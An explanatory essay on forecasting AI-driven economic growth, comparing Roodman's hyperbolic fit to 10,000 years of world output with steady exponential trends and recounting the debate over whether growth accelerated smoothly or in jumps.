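# Which historical growth trend should guide forecasts of AI-driven economic growth

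## What an outside view of economic growth is

Forecasts of economic growth usually start by finding the pattern in a past series, such as national income, and extending it. The recent past is the obvious guide to next year's growth. The choice of trend is much less obvious when the question is whether artificial intelligence that could do most human work would make the world economy grow many times faster at some point this century. Forecasters have three historical trends to choose from. World output has grown faster and faster over roughly the last 10,000 years. Since 1900 it has grown at a fairly steady rate. Income per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. Extending the long acceleration to 2100 gives growth far faster than any on record, while extending either of the steady trends gives growth at roughly today's rate.

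### Inside and outside views

An outside view is a forecast based on past data or on how similar cases turned out. An inside view is based on the particulars of the case, such as what AI systems can do, which jobs they could take over, and how quickly firms would build the machines to run them.

The distinction between inside and outside views comes from the psychology of prediction, and in particular from an episode in the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. Everyone, including Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked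 Fox how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish the book.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman says the team guessed badly because it extrapolated from the information in front of it. The members knew how long two chapters had taken, but those were the easy ones, and nobody could foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems to come. Fox's figures supplied what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, which is what one would expect of a case knowing only its category. The forecaster then adjusts that prediction up or down for the particulars of the case. Kahneman adds that the outside view's accuracy in his own case was a fluke, so the argument for it has to rest on general grounds.

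Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had already made that argument in *Intuitive Prediction*. A building opens on time only if deliveries arrive on schedule, workers don't strike, the weather holds, and nothing else causes a delay. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 40 percent, and people who think through a plan are bad at judging how such risks add up. Asking how long similar projects usually take avoids this problem, because their completion times already include delays from mishaps.

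They also proposed a way to combine the two views. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of that kind sell 4,000 on average. If the editor's hunches correlate with actual sales at 0.6, the forecast should keep only 0.6 of the gap between hunch and average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The weaker the correlation, the closer the forecast stays to the average. Kahneman and Tversky admit that a method that pulls forecasts toward the average will hardly ever predict an outcome beyond the range already seen, even when one is coming. They thought this limitation acceptable for book sales, since the alternative is to predict far too many bestsellers. Whether it is acceptable for the world economy is harder to judge, because the question there is whether growth will go beyond that range.

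### The reference class problem

To take an outside view, a forecaster must first choose a reference class, which is the set of past cases the forecast draws on, or the stretch of data if the forecast extends a trend. Fox's choice was easy because he knew of several teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Kahneman and Tversky warn that forecasters will more often think of several classes. A new book, for example, belongs with the author's other books, with books on the same topic, and with hard-cover novels in general. If those groups have averaged sales of 20,000, 6,000 and 4,000 copies, there are three outside views of the same book, and a forecaster cannot choose between them from the sales figures alone.

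Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one is used. Choosing the class that most resembles the case does not solve the problem, because each added detail shrinks the class until it contains only the case itself, whose outcome is not yet known. Kahneman and Tversky describe the choice as a trade-off. A broad class gives a good estimate of the average but may include cases too different to compare. The cases in a narrow class are more alike, but the new case may fall outside the range they cover.

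An outside view is especially awkward for world growth because there is only one world economy. Fox could think of other teams, but a growth forecaster has to use some stretch of that economy's own past as the reference class. The forecaster decides where the stretch begins, which quantity to track and what shape of curve to fit, and each decision can change the answer. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on outcomes, because those outcomes lie in the distant future. They suggested starting from the present distribution and adjusting it for the long-term trend, but that helps only if the forecaster knows which trend is the long-term one.

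The choice of which quantity to forecast can matter as much as the choice of years. Kahneman and Tversky recommend forecasting a project's percentage cost overrun instead of its cost, because overruns are easier to compare across projects. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) similarly studies how the world economy's growth rate has changed as the economy has become larger. Although 30 percent a year is far outside the range of past growth rates, another large increase in the growth rate would resemble earlier ones. An outside view based on past accelerations can therefore support a forecast of unprecedented growth.

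All three trends are outside views in the broad sense, but Roodman reserves the term for the long acceleration. He calls the forecast of steady growth an inside view because it relies on specifics such as population projections. *Historical economic growth trends*, a short survey by the research group AI Impacts, compares the long acceleration with the slower growth of recent decades and leaves open which should carry more weight.

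### Measuring the world economy

The trends also measure different things, which causes some of the confusion when people compare them. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income, so GWP also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. If the population doubles and average income stays the same, GWP doubles even though people are no richer on average. GWP per person removes this effect of population growth.

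Frontier income per person is narrower still. The frontier is the country or group of countries with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person, and economists usually use the United States to represent it. Frontier growth depends on new technology. A poorer country can grow faster for a time by adopting existing technology, which economists call catch-up growth. China's total output grew an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018. Japan also grew fast while it was catching up, then slowed.

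These pieces fit together exactly. Average world income equals frontier income multiplied by the ratio of world income to frontier income. So:

GWP = population × frontier income per person × (world income per person ÷ frontier income per person)

When quantities are multiplied together, the growth rate of the product is very nearly the sum of their growth rates, as long as those rates are small. World growth is therefore population growth plus frontier growth plus growth in the ratio. For the world as a whole, catch-up means growth in the ratio.

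By Roodman's figures, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. World population grows about 1 percent a year, and income per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Subtracting both from 3.7 leaves about 1 percent a year for catch-up. This split is rough because it combines a two-century American average with two decades of world data. American income per person has grown more slowly than that average since 2000, so catch-up probably contributed somewhat more.

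The split matters for long forecasts because the parts have different prospects. Catch-up growth ends once the rest of the world reaches the frontier, and United Nations demographers expect population growth to slow. Frontier growth is the only part with no obvious reason to end, so many economists build their long-run forecasts around it.

### Shapes of growth

Doubling times are the easiest way to tell the curves apart. Under exponential growth a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. At 2 percent a year the doubling time is 35 years, and at 3 percent it is a little over 23.

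Super-exponential growth means the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. World output has grown this way over the very long run. Davidson says GWP took around 3,000 years to double ten thousand years ago, took hundreds of years until about 1700, and has doubled every 20 to 30 years since 1900. The early figures are highly uncertain, but he thinks it is clear that growth was far slower then.

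Hyperbolic growth is a particular kind of super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises with a power of the level of output:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s is a constant, and B is a positive number that sets how strongly output affects its own growth rate. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B and divides the time the next doubling takes by the same factor. If B were zero, the growth rate would be constant and output would grow exponentially.

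If B = 1, each doubling of output takes half as long as the last. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and the infinite series of doublings fits into 200 years. The curve therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, called the explosion date. Any B above zero produces an explosion date, including Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for GWP, at which each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

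No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the explosion date should not be read as a literal forecast. Growth becomes extremely fast some years before that date. In the B = 1 example, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, so it is 1 percent with a century to go, 10 percent with a decade to go, and above 30 percent only in about the last four years. Super-exponential growth need not have an explosion date. Roodman describes an older model, by Lee, in which population and technology can grow ever faster yet stay finite at every date.

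### The 30 percent threshold

None of these shapes determines how fast the economy is growing at a given moment, so forecasters also need a threshold. The usual one comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), the full study behind the summary quoted above. It defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's rate. At 30 percent a year, the world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. Davidson illustrates the difference with electrification, which took about 70 years in Britain and the United States, from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

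The 30 percent threshold is a round number, and growth of 29 percent would not be meaningfully different. It is also very high, since even China's 9.5 percent is less than a third of it. When Davidson assigns probabilities to explosive growth, he measures growth per person and counts only a period of more than ten years, so a single year of recovery from a disaster would not qualify.

World economic growth comes from population growth, catch-up by poorer countries, and growth in income per person at the frontier. If the first two kept adding about 1 percent a year each, frontier income per person would have to rise by about 27 percent a year for total growth to reach 30 percent. Explosive growth would therefore have to come mostly from the frontier, where the long-run rate has been close to 2 percent.

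Not everyone defines explosive growth by a 30 percent threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls growth explosive when feedback from research and investment outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so that growth keeps accelerating. Under this definition, an economy that has just sped up from 2 percent growth to 2.1 percent and will go on accelerating counts as explosive, while one that grows at a constant 30 percent does not. The 30 percent threshold classifies both economies the opposite way, at least until the accelerating one reaches 30 percent.

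### The three candidate trends

The table shows what each trend measures and implies. The data behind the trends differ greatly in length and quality. For the years since 1900, economists can study growth country by country. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019), for example, does this with income per person in 113 countries. The oldest figures for world output, however, are rough reconstructions. The last column gives the result of extending each trend on its own, without adjusting for anything a forecaster might know about AI.

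| Trend | Quantity measured | Years covered | Shape assumed | Explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run acceleration | GWP | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Hyperbolic | All but certain: Roodman's median explosion date is 2047 |
| World trend since 1900 | GWP, or income per person country by country | 1900 to the present (to 2017 in Müller and colleagues) | Exponential, about 3 percent a year for GWP | Nearly ruled out: growth stays around a tenth of the threshold |
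| Frontier trend | Income per person in the United States | About 1870 to the present | Exponential, about 2 percent a year | Nearly ruled out: world growth stays slightly above 2 percent |

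## The hyperbolic curve fitted to 10,000 years of world output

The forecast of explosive growth this century comes from fitting the hyperbolic equation growth rate = s × Y^B, where Y is world output, to 10,000 years of data. If B is above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date, and both the forecast and the main objection to it follow from this.

### Why any B above zero leads to infinity

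The equation is easiest to solve by following a different quantity. Let x stand for 1 ÷ Y^B, which shrinks as output grows. When output rises by a small percentage, x falls by B times that percentage. The yearly change in x is therefore

change in x = −B × (growth rate of Y) × x = −B × s × Y^B × (1 ÷ Y^B) = −B × s

The output terms cancel, so x falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line has to reach zero, and x reaches zero only when output is infinite. If T is the number of years left until then, x equals B × s × T, and turning x back into output gives

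Y = (B × s × T)^(−1/B)

growth rate = 1 ÷ (B × T)

The second formula also gives the number of years until the curve reaches infinity, which is 1 ÷ (B × growth rate). If B is 0.55, that is about 180 years for an economy growing at 1 percent a year and about 45 years for one growing at 4 percent.

A small positive B postpones the date at which the curve reaches infinite output but does not remove it. If B is 0.55, each doubling of output takes 68 percent as long as the one before, and all remaining doublings together take about 3.2 times as long as the next one. If B is 0.05, each doubling takes nearly 97 percent as long as the one before, and the remaining doublings take about 29 times as long as the next one. The doubling time stays constant only if B is exactly zero, and it rises if B is negative, so that growth slows as the economy gets larger.

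Anyone who projects the curve forward therefore assumes that B was above zero in the past and still is. Researchers can test the first claim with a long data series, but figures for ancient Rome provide little evidence about the second.

### Why growth might feed on itself

Economists explain a positive B by a feedback loop between population and ideas. For most of history, extra output went into feeding more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop speeds up because everyone can use an idea at once. The design for a better plough can improve every farm in the world, even though each plough works on only one farm at a time. Doubling the world's workers and tools roughly doubles output, so doubling its stock of ideas as well more than doubles output. Economists call this increasing returns.

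*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to Roodman's technical paper, gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, investment quadruples along with output, so each input gains four units instead of one, going from 2 to 6. Tripling all four inputs multiplies output by nine (3 × 3), from 4 to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

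If technology instead improves at a fixed rate regardless of the size of the economy, as in Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth is steady rather than accelerating. But growth can still accelerate despite some decline in the productivity of research. Roodman points out that ideas may be getting harder to find while the world's capacity to pay for the search keeps growing.

### A doomsday date that has now passed

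The first well-known curve of this kind described population. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* that dated doomsday to Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Their fit corresponds to a B of about 1.01, which means that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size.

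Von Foerster and his colleagues tried a hyperbolic curve because they thought a larger population might grow faster. They argued that people can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment. Biologists usually assume the opposite, that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had wanted to press people to act on population growth and to show how hopeless it is to project an unchanging model into the future.

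The curve forecast population well for about thirty years. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby's note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", correctly reported that population was ahead of the curve. The formula gives about 5 billion people for 1990, and the actual figure was 5.3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The error then grew quickly. The formula gives about 7 billion people for 2000, when the actual figure was 6.1 billion, and more than 23 billion for 2019, when it was 7.6 billion. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula had population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. When that November date passed last month, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

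By the mid-1970s, population growth had already fallen below the rate the formula required. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, by Roodman's account, and has since halved because families in one country after another chose to have fewer children. The population itself stayed above the curve for almost two more decades, since it had built up a lead and slower growth takes time to affect a total. So a total can stay close to a hyperbolic curve for years after the process behind the curve has changed, and this could be true of world output.

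### From population to output

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer strengthened the case for the hyperbolic population curve by building a population series reaching back a million years and deriving the equation from a model in which technology grows with population while income per person stays near subsistence. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted population as a function of the date, whereas Kremer tested how well each population figure predicted growth up to the next one. Roodman reports that this gave a B of 1.03 for the full series and 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, when Kremer stopped the series in 1960. The lower value for the full series is what one would expect, because it includes three more decades in which population kept rising while its growth rate fell.

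Roodman went further for two main reasons. He thought output measured a society's capacity to innovate better than population did, and he thought Kremer's statistics treated chance inconsistently. Kremer's method adds a random error to each period's growth, but in a system with feedback, a shock in one period also affects later ones. A plague that kills a third of the population also removes the ideas those people would have had, which lowers every later figure.

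Roodman's model builds such shocks in. Informally, it says that

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where δ is a constant rate of decay or improvement that does not depend on the size of the economy. The shocks arrive continuously, using mathematics that financial economists developed to price options. This lets the model handle a series whose first two figures are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart. It also produces a range of possible histories. In one set of twenty simulated paths starting from the world of 10,000 BCE, Roodman found one that exploded by 3000 BCE and others that had not exploded by 5000 CE. He had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output a mere possibility. It didn't.

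### Roodman's estimates

The series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a gross world product (GWP) of $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 with 7.6 billion people and a GWP of $73.6 trillion. Most of the modern figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. The earliest figures are educated guesses, and Roodman gives them about a third of the weight of recent ones.

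Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from 2019 output, half of the simulated paths explode by 2047, and the 95 percent range for that median date is about 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman also tested the hyperbolic model against an exponential one and decisively rejected the exponential model.

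All of these figures assume that the equation is correct. The 1 in 10^69 figure also assumes that the process behind the last 12,000 years of growth still operates, which is the point in dispute. The test against exponential growth shows only that one constant growth rate cannot describe both the Stone Age and the twentieth century, which few people would deny. It does not rule out that growth accelerated for millennia and then stopped accelerating.

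The table gives the results for different samples and series. In each row the date is the median, counting forward from 2019.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (Roodman's preferred sample) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
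| GWP since 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |
| GWP per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 |
| French income per person since 10,000 BCE | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 |

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the projected date of the explosion. Roodman divided the oldest figures by about 2.7 and later ones by smaller factors, depending on how uncertain each was, and the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying by the same factors moved it to 2043. Critics have other doubts about the ancient figures, but errors of this size that all run in the same direction would not push the explosion beyond this century.

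The treatment of recent data matters far more. Using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade delays the predicted explosion by 26 years in the series that starts in 10,000 BCE. Roodman prefers the figures per decade because annual output swings around its trend. A slower year often follows a boom, which could make the fitted model show growth slowing as the economy gets larger. His argument is reasonable, but the delay shows how much the predicted date depends on which data are used for the last 70 years of a 12,000-year series.

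The projected explosion date also depends on when the series stops. In a separate check, Roodman ended his preferred series in 2000, and the median explosion date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047, so the projected explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. The same check using the economist Brad De Long's alternative historical figures gave an explosion in 2022.

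### Population and income per person

Population and GWP have almost the same B, which sets how quickly growth accelerates, but their explosion dates are 128 years apart because the date also depends on current growth. Roodman's population estimates imply growth of about 1.2 percent in 2019, close to the actual rate. The formula for the years left then puts the explosion about 150 years away. His GWP estimates imply growth of about 7.1 percent in 2019, which puts the explosion within three decades.

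World output grew by an average of 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, about half the 7.1 percent that the curve gives for 2019. If the curve keeps its B of 0.55 but starts from the actual rate, the explosion is about 49 years away, around 2068. The slower start alone delays the predicted explosion by about two decades but still leaves it within this century.

The fits to income per person are much worse. Income per person barely moved for thousands of years before rising sharply. In Roodman's series, the world average was $400 in 10,000 BCE and still only $712 in 1820. The model can only fit such a sudden rise with a high B, but a high B makes it unlikely to stay flat for so long. When Roodman started simulations from 10,000 BCE, the median path reached infinity before 6800 BCE for GWP per person and before 6600 BCE for France.

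He had chosen France to represent the frontier because it has unusually long records, including wages paid to workers on Chartres Cathedral, and because it was fairly close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. The French series gives the weakest evidence against exponential growth. Its p-value of 0.016 is still low enough to reject the exponential model, but the p-values for the other series round to zero at three decimal places.

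Roodman had expected the curve to fit income per person poorly. Output can be reinvested to produce more output, but income per person cannot be reinvested in itself. It depends on both output and population, which a model with one variable cannot track separately. The poor fit still limits what the GWP result can support. For most of the 12,000 years, GWP grew mainly because population did, so the long record is largely evidence about how population growth responds to the size of the economy. A future explosion would have to come mostly from income per person, which the curve fits badly.

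### Where output has left the curve

The GWP curve's errors follow a pattern. The next table compares actual growth in several periods with the growth rates that Roodman's preferred estimates give for the output levels at the start and end of each period. If the curve described a period well, actual growth would lie between those two rates.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted curve, start to end of period |
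|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 0.02% to 0.16% |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% to 0.20% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% | 0.20% to 0.32% |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.31% | 0.32% to 0.56% |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 0.56% to 1.2% |
| 1913 to 1960 | 2.4% | 1.2% to 2.2% |
| 1960 to 1990 | 4.0% | 2.2% to 4.1% |
| 1990 to 2019 | 3.5% | 4.1% to 7.1% |

World output grew more slowly than the curve implies for most of the 1,800 years before 1820. In the first millennium it grew at about a quarter of the fitted rate. From 1820 to 1913 it grew faster than the curve's rate for 1913, the highest in that period, and since 1990 it has grown more slowly than the curve's rate for 1990, the lowest since then.

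Roodman found the same pattern with a formal test. For each date, he calculated where actual output fell in the range of outcomes the model predicted from the previous figure. If the model were right, these positions would be scattered evenly and at random. Instead, they climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and from 1960 onwards each is lower than the one before. A test for such runs rejects the model (p = 0.007). The positions pass a test of their overall spread, but Roodman suspects this is only because 35 observations are too few to expose the problem.

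He then made the test harder by fitting the model only to data from before each date it was predicting. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions based on data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included the early industrial revolution. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were at low percentiles.

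These misses weaken the case for 2047. The industrial revolution was too large and too sudden for the model's random shocks to explain, which is some evidence that growth rose in a jump. The long slowdown since 1960 suggests that the process changed at about the time population growth peaked. Roodman accepts that this is possible, but he notes that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, so the recent one could be a pause lasting a century or so.

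The gap has widened since his data end. To stay on a curve that explodes in 2047, world output would have had to rise by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, or 7.7 percent a year. Instead, it shrank in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic began, and the recovery that followed fell far short of making up the difference.

### What to make of infinite output

An obvious objection is that a model that predicts infinite output must be wrong. Solow acknowledged that exponential growth also passes any limit eventually, but he thought it quite another matter to predict that output would exceed "any stated bound before Christmas".

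The usual reply is that every model holds only within limits. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who call such infinities "mathematical idealisations" and take them as signs of an approaching change of regime. Newton's laws fail near the speed of light but are accurate enough for designing a bridge. On this view, the curve could describe growth well up to some very high rate, beyond which a factor the model omits would dominate.

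Roodman suggests three such factors. The model treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads instantly, but inventions take time to build and adopt. It also fixes the share of output invested, although people would surely change their behaviour if the economy began doubling every few months. Finally, it leaves out the limits set by energy and natural resources.

If time lags were the only constraint, output would stay finite but could still become enormous, and Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause. Natural resources could alter the outcome completely. He simulated an economy whose resources slowly renew themselves and shrink as production uses them up. The renewal brought the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the take-off then exhausted the resources and output collapsed to almost nothing. A model of accelerating growth therefore doesn't have to predict infinite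 output, and the infinities in simpler versions are not a good enough reason to reject all models of this type.

That answers Solow's objection, but it means the curve must break down at some point, and the equation doesn't determine when. The forecast holds only if the breakdown comes after growth passes 30 percent a year, which the curve reaches about six years before the explosion. The population curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of data when it broke down at a growth rate of about 2 percent a year, and no physical limit caused the breakdown. If the output curve has broken down in the same way, it did so when growth was around 4 percent a year.

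Roodman reads the infinities as a sign of instability, not as a literal forecast for 2047. When growth depends on the size of the economy, small differences build on themselves, and the economy tends to take off or collapse instead of growing steadily. He concludes that forecasters who expect growth to settle at 2 or 3 percent a year are underestimating how much it could change in either direction. The long record supports that conclusion far better than it supports any particular date, because growth rates have changed enormously before, whether or not they followed a smooth curve.

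## Whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps

The hyperbolic curve describes a trend only if the growth rate kept rising for most of the 12,000 years it covers. If growth instead stayed low for thousands of years and then rose once, around the industrial revolution, a curve fitted to the whole record would still have a positive B, but there would be no long acceleration to extend. The step-change view is that growth rates rose in a few such jumps. Choosing between the two accounts depends largely on how fast the world economy grew before about 1500, for which the evidence is very poor.

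### How economists estimate ancient output

Nobody measured output in the ancient world, so economists multiply a guess at world population by a guess at average income. For population, Roodman and Kremer both rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). For income, Roodman assumes $400 a year, about enough to live on, in 10,000 BCE and earlier, and takes Maddison's figures for 1 CE ($467), 1000 ($453) and 1500 ($566). He fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series drops between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, even though historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

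Brad De Long inferred ancient incomes from ancient population growth, working backwards from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when population growth and income per person rose together. He estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 over the first millennium, while Maddison estimated that it fell slightly. In both series, nearly all the apparent information about ancient growth comes from the population figures.

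Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, calls those figures "educated guess-work". McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but they do not independently confirm one another. Newberry found that most authors adjust earlier estimates, many of them taken from McEvedy and Jones, who had drawn on work from the 1940s.

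The economic historian Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, objects to running statistics on these numbers at all. Guinnane writes that for most countries, the figures for years before 1500 are "little more than guesses". McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so using their numbers to test a theory of economic growth risks circularity.

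### Constant growth from 5000 BCE to 1600

Even taken at face value, the figures give little support to the idea that growth accelerated steadily. The table shows McEvedy and Jones's world population totals and the average growth rates they imply.

| Period | World population, start to end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 4 million to 5 million | 0.004% |
| 5000 to 1000 BCE | 5 million to 50 million | 0.06% |
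| 1000 BCE to 1 CE | 50 million to 170 million | 0.12% |
| 1 to 1000 | 170 million to 265 million | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1600 | 265 million to 545 million | 0.12% |
| 1600 to 1800 | 545 million to 900 million | 0.25% |

Population growth sped up as farming spread, fluctuated without a clear trend for 6,600 years, then sped up again. It averaged about 0.07 percent a year both from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and from 1 CE to 1600. The population grew about a hundredfold over those 6,600 years, so with a B of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen more than tenfold.

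The population figures are too uncertain to establish constant growth either. If 115 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 170 million, growth after that date was about one and a half times as fast as before it. That error is well within the range of plus or minus 75 percent that Roodman uses for 1 CE.

### Garfinkel's case against steady acceleration

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested the idea more formally. He fitted the hyperbolic equation, with population in place of output and b in place of B, to data starting in 10,000 BCE, then added later observations one at a time. The estimate of b was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

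When he gave longer periods more weight, his estimate of b was above zero for most of the record, mainly because of a single observation, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. When he dropped that observation, b was again indistinguishable from zero until around the industrial revolution.

Including the industrial revolution in the data doesn't show whether growth accelerated steadily or in jumps, because a single jump is enough to produce a positive b. Garfinkel imagines a world with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2 percent a year afterwards. The equation fitted to that world has a b well above zero, and so predicts infinite output, even though the growth rate changed only once.

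He also looked at archaeological studies that estimate past populations by counting remains, such as charcoal and bones, from different periods. Most of their graphs show short, steep bursts of growth, often followed by a flat or falling population. But he relied on the published graphs and didn't run his own statistics, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that such data cannot help decide the question.

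Garfinkel's main conclusion is that we know very little about premodern growth. He leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which the industrial revolution changed how growth worked, partly because most prominent economic historians describe it that way. The revolution was also local. It began in Britain, while China made little technical progress despite having comparable technology and roughly thirty times as many people. That is hard to explain if growth depends mainly on how many people there are to have ideas. Population size also explains little about differences in growth between countries today. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea.

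Before coal, almost all useful energy came from plants, whether people ate them, burned them or fed them to animals. The supply of land therefore limited how much energy each person could use. Garfinkel suspects that limits like this roughly capped premodern growth, and that growth below the cap followed no neat curve.

### What Roodman and Christiano replied

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman first objected that Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, the value Kremer found, even though any B above zero leads to infinite output. Garfinkel agreed. The range from his regressions, −0.2 to 0.5, includes both zero and values such as 0.4, which would eventually produce an explosion, so we can't determine from the data before 1700 whether B is above zero.

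Roodman's second objection was that a claim about "fit" can't be tested unless its author specifies how the errors behave. If someone proposes that population follows a certain curve plus an error term, but says nothing more about the errors, then every curve fits perfectly, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses. If the author assumes, for example, that the errors are independent of one another, then a long run of misses in the same direction counts against the curve. Garfinkel accepted this too, but said that with data this bad he would give little weight to any result that depended on such details.

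Roodman's own model specifies how its errors behave, and it made several prediction errors in a row around the industrial revolution. He told Garfinkel that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes could all be in the past. But he found no simple theory that would generate a series of them. Economists have models of the shift from farming to industry, but these typically explain one transition and give no reason to expect more.

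The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that steady acceleration deserves more initial credence because it is the simpler model. A step-change model needs a growth rate for each era and a date for each jump. With that many adjustable numbers, it can fit many different histories, so Christiano gives it less credit for fitting the actual one. He also argued that growth since 1500 rose too gradually to fit a model that switches between constant rates. Garfinkel replied that a transition can take a few centuries, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas gave the population a one-off boost in the same period.

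They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel had listed many ways in which modern economies differ from premodern ones, including energy, education, transport and political institutions. Christiano replied that if all of these matter, growth should have risen gradually unless something made them change together. Garfinkel offered the historian Robert Allen's account as an example of how that could happen. Expanding trade raised English wages, which made it worth inventing labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made the machines affordable to run. Work in trade and manufacturing also spread literacy, and the resulting technology and research then sustained growth. This account is plausible, though Garfinkel says he never finds such stories fully satisfying.

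Christiano conceded the point about ancient data. The standard figures show faster growth from 1 CE to 1500 than over the previous 10,000 years, but the two rates would be equal if the population in 1 CE was about 230 million instead of 170 million. He noted that discarding those centuries also removes evidence against his view, since growth in the first millennium was slower than the hyperbolic curve predicts.

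The parsimony argument is weaker than it appears because a single smooth curve does not fit the record well. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, rejects any sudden take-off and argues that population grew hyperbolically for 89 percent of the period, but he needs three separate curves to get that result. On his curves, the growth rate falls from 0.25 percent a year to 0.06 percent between 500 BCE and 500 CE. A theory of steady acceleration loses much of its simplicity if the acceleration has to restart twice. Nielsen also treats the agreement between population estimates as a sign of excellent data, which is hard to accept given Newberry's account of the copying.

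### Kremer's five regions

Kremer's 1993 paper also offers evidence that does not depend on ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas at the end of the ice age separated groups of people who then had little or no contact until about 1500. Kremer compared five regions: the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa; the Americas; mainland Australia; Tasmania; and tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland. He assumed the regions started with similar technology, so the larger ones began with more people. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions.

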